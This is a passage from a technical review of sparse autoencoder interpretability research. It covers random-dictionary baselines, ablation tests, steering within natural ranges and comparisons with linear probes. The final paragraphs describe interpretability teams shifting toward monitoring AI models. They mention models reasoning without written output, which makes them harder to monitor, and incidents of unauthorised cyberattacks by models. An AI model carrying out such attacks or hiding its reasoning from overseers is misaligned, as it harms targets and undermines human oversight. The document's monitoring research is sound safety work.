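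The strictly random versions did worse on most tests. Their R² was about 0.6, and only about 30 per cent of atoms with random encoder directions had description scores above 0.7. The exception was a test that picks the single best atom for recognising a concept, such as a profession or a language. Random atoms with a trained encoder matched the full SAE's accuracy of 0.70, as expected, since the encoder decides when an atom responds. Random encoder directions still reached 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing, because among tens of thousands of directions some will separate the examples by luck.

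A test of causal editing gave similar results. The researchers transferred the strengths of some atoms from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as the city's language. The full SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 with at least 160 active atoms. Random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62, and random encoder directions scored 0.63. The editing method learns which atoms to transfer, which probably makes up for some of the randomness.

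Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types had an R² of 0.71. Yet TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This was a hard test, because the number of active features was about 20 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7 per cent for 160 active atoms in Gemma. But it shows that an SAE can have a respectable R² and still miss most of the features.

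A related check is whether a score improves as an SAE trains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran the SAEBench tests on snapshots from throughout training and found that some scores got worse. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Removing a feature

To remove an atom, a researcher subtracts its strength times its direction from the activation and lets the later layers run as usual. Removing anything is likely to do some damage, so the result means little without a control.

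In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on tasks that depend on the prompt. In the copying task, for example, a random series of words is followed by "enlarged", and when the series appears again, the model has to answer "enlarged". They simultaneously removed all atoms that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. As a control, they removed the same number of other atoms with similar frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times. Before the removal, the model answered every example correctly. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

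| Task | SAE | Atoms removed | Selected atoms removed | Control atoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | ReLU | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| Copying a word | TopK | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Giving the label for a set of words | TopK | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Applying a rule about invented words | ReLU | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| Applying a rule about invented words | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 |
| Translating a word | TopK | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

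The selected atoms mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. But the ReLU atoms for copying mattered only slightly more than others, even though they were active on nearly every example. The test also evaluates atoms in groups, so it doesn't show that the model depends on each one.

Single atoms are easier to judge when it is clear what they should affect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied atoms that respond to only one token in the vocabulary. They analysed 3.9 million features across six models and compared SAEs from three families at every layer. Deleting a single-token atom lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 conditions. Deletions in early layers disrupted later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

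The results depended more on the SAE family than on size within a family. With the LlamaScope family, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, so a token that had been tenth on the model's list would usually be no lower than twentieth. Cho and colleagues conclude that these atoms are locally redundant. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the network has no use for the information, because other atoms may carry it too.

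### The same feature in different contexts

Removing an atom always changes the activation along the same direction, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs depending on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this by removing one atom in up to 64 contexts and recording the change in the model's score for every token. If vᵢ is the change in context i, scaled to length 1, the consistency of the effect is

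C = average of vᵢ · vⱼ over all pairs of different contexts

If removing an atom lowered only the score for "France" in every context, C would be 1. If it lowered the score for "apple" in half of the contexts and "car" in the other half, C would be about 0.5. If it lowered the score for a different word each time, C would be 0.

Of 239 atoms selected for the prompt-based tasks, counting an atom once for each task it served, only three had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. A varying direction makes sense for an atom that helps with copying, because the word to copy keeps changing. But few atoms for facts about cities had a single consistent direction either, only 25 of the roughly 10,600 with enough data. Depending on the SAE, another 14 to 36 per cent had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

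These categories depend on cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and the results come from one layer of one fairly small model. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about naming a feature by a single effect, as with the neuron that contributes "John". That neuron's direct contribution to the output may be quite stable, but its effect through later layers could vary.

### Causes and effects in images

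Han and colleagues looked for features like "despair", whose strongest patch doesn't contain what causes the response, and judged the mismatches by eye. Before layer 9, they found mismatches only in features of the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. This part of their work explains what causes a feature to respond, but not how the feature affects later computation.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) examine what a feature changes by raising or lowering an atom's strength in the patches where it is most active. A separate decoder then turns the altered activations back into an image. These images can distinguish atoms whose strongest examples look alike. For example, two atoms may respond to the same part of a patterned surface, although one represents whether the pattern is there and the other represents how dense it is.

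To test whether these images help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, evidence about an atom and asked which of two similar photographs activates it more. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Part of the results:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Cars, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 65.5% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and altered images | 68.2% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
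| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Across four datasets and two encoders, altered images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.8 points in 14 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the two on ImageNet with DINOv3. Adding weak examples to the strong ones always raised accuracy, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and takes much less computation. The altered images also depend on how the separate decoder responds to the change. They can make a feature's name more precise, but a network that classifies birds might still not use the feature.

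### Carrying a removal to another dictionary

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines removal with the question of whether separate training runs find the same atoms. The study pairs each atom with its closest counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. It removes each atom separately and compares the changes in a vision encoder's output, δ and δ′, across many images:

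error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

The removal "carries" if the error is at most 0.25. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, it carried for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs. It never carried when the second SAE's atoms were random or when Li shuffled the pairs.

Random dictionaries seem unable to pass this test, though they can pass some of those that Korznikov and colleagues examined. But this is partly built into the test, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any trained atom and so can hardly ever have the same effect. The wide range among trained SAEs is more informative. Li's SAEs were also fairly dense, with as many as 552 active atoms per patch at one layer.

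The same formula, applied to what the two atoms contribute before the later layers run, gives

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms' directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their strengths across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. This cheaper version predicted the output test correctly for at least 98.7 per cent of pairs. It also shows how strict the test is. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For it to be 0.25 or less, cρ has to be at least 0.87. Researchers often count atoms from two runs as the same if c is at least 0.7, as Paulo and Belrose did, but at exactly 0.7 the error can't fall below 0.51. Two atoms can therefore be similar enough to share a name and still not be interchangeable in an experiment.

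### Steering within the normal range

Steering can change a network's behaviour as the feature's name would predict, so it often looks like the most convincing evidence for the feature. But a strong enough push can also make the network behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examines two SAE atoms that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. One responds to names that the model can recall facts about, and the other, the "unknown" atom, responds to names that it can't. Adding the "unknown" atom's direction to the activation makes the model decline to answer questions, but the vector usually added is about twice as long as the activation itself. When Che and Li kept the atom's value within the range it takes on real inputs, the model declined barely more often than it did without the intervention.

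Che and Li then ran a stricter test on pairs of similar questions, one about an unknown name and one about a known name. *Installation* copies the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one, and *removal* does the reverse. They report each effect as a share of the natural difference between the two cases. In an invented example, the model declines 80 per cent of questions about unknown names and 10 per cent of those about known names, a difference of 70 points. If installation raises the 10 per cent to 17, it scores 7/70, or 0.1, and if removal lowers the 80 per cent to 45, it scores 35/70, or 0.5.

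Installing either published atom's natural value reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A separately fitted direction for refusing instructions did work at natural values, so the test can detect such effects. Che and Li found the same problem without an SAE, using a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction worked well and removing it did little, while in Gemma removing it worked better than installing it.

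Either pattern can arise when several components are involved. If either of two components is enough to make the model decline, installing one has a large effect and removing one has none, whereas if both are needed, installing one has no effect and removing one has a large effect. In a third test, which helps to separate these cases, the researcher damages an earlier layer, restores only the feature's value in a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Restoring the direction had little effect in Gemma or Llama. That fits Gemma needing several components at once. If Llama had redundant components, restoring one should have brought the behaviour back, so redundancy alone doesn't explain Llama's result.

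SAE features can pass these tests. A set of 147 features in Pythia-70M, which other researchers had linked to subject-verb number agreement, scored high on both installation and use, even with nouns that hadn't been used to find the set. The result was strongest when Che and Li wrote the values into the model by adding the change along the atoms' own directions, and weaker when they adjusted the activation until the SAE's encoder output the intended values.

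Choosing features by their connections to later layers may help find ones that steer a model well. In a preliminary note in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic reported that these connections predict which features will change a model's behaviour.

### Moving along a manifold

If a feature is one piece of a curve, pushing it harder moves the activation away from the curve. Take the idealised circle of weekdays, where Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), 51 degrees further round. Suppose an atom points towards Tuesday, and a researcher adds more and more of it to an activation for Monday:

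| Amount of the atom added | Angle reached | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 26° | 1.8 |
| 5 | 44° | 5.7 |

Even the largest push doesn't reach Tuesday's angle, and it leaves the activation nearly six times as far from the centre as any real weekday. To reach Tuesday, the researcher has to remove Monday at the same time, with a step of (−0.38, 0.78). Even a straight line can be a problem for days further apart, because halfway from Monday to Thursday it passes within 0.22 of the centre, and Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved towards the centre when the day was uncertain. A path along the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

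Bhalla and colleagues think this is why steering with single atoms is often weak or unreliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations in small steps between average positions, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The same happened in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code.

A smooth change in a network's output is weak evidence on its own, because output scores vary continuously with activations. Moving the activations gradually from one point to another can change the output gradually whether or not real activations lie along the path. For weekdays, real activations apparently don't lie along it, since Gupta and colleagues found gaps between the days. Colours are a better test because intermediate shades exist, and the model should name them at the right places along the path.

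Blocks allow the same kind of movement, since a researcher can change the position within a block while keeping its norm fixed. Fel and colleagues have used blocks to steer SDXL, an image generator. It is hard to judge from selected pictures how often the method works, even though it is easy to see whether any one picture changed as intended. Both demonstrations need success rates, measured on inputs and features chosen in advance, and a comparison with single-atom pushes of the same size. De Senneville and colleagues reported such numbers for their decoder directions.

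### Dictionaries against simple probes

A feature can pass all of these tests and still be less useful than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and others compared classifiers that use SAE atoms with ordinary ones, such as linear probes, on 113 datasets. They expected SAEs to help where labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or where the test data differed from the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results.

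Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds that weren't in the training data. Classifiers that used a few SAE atoms generalised less well. The team gave SAEs a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later described a broader move from reverse-engineering networks towards solving specific safety problems.

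Kenny Peng and others replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. If someone already has labels for a known concept, there is little reason to expect an unsupervised method to beat a probe. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, such as the group of atoms for uncertain scientific measurements that Bhalla and colleagues found by accident.

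This is a good reply, and it changes which checks matter. A suggestion that holds up on new data is useful even if another training run would have missed it. The random baselines still apply because people can also describe some atoms in a dictionary with random encoder directions. Researchers could measure how much training an SAE helps with discovery by comparing how many suggestions from trained and random dictionaries hold up on new data.

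Anthropic, which did much of the early work on SAEs for language models, has also changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

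The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour from activations and to trace the causes of incidents such as unauthorised cyberattacks by models. For detection, a monitor can use any feature that reliably accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the model uses it. Tracing the cause of an attack requires identifying something that influenced the model's decision, so the team needs to test the effects of removing the feature and of installing it at normal strengths.
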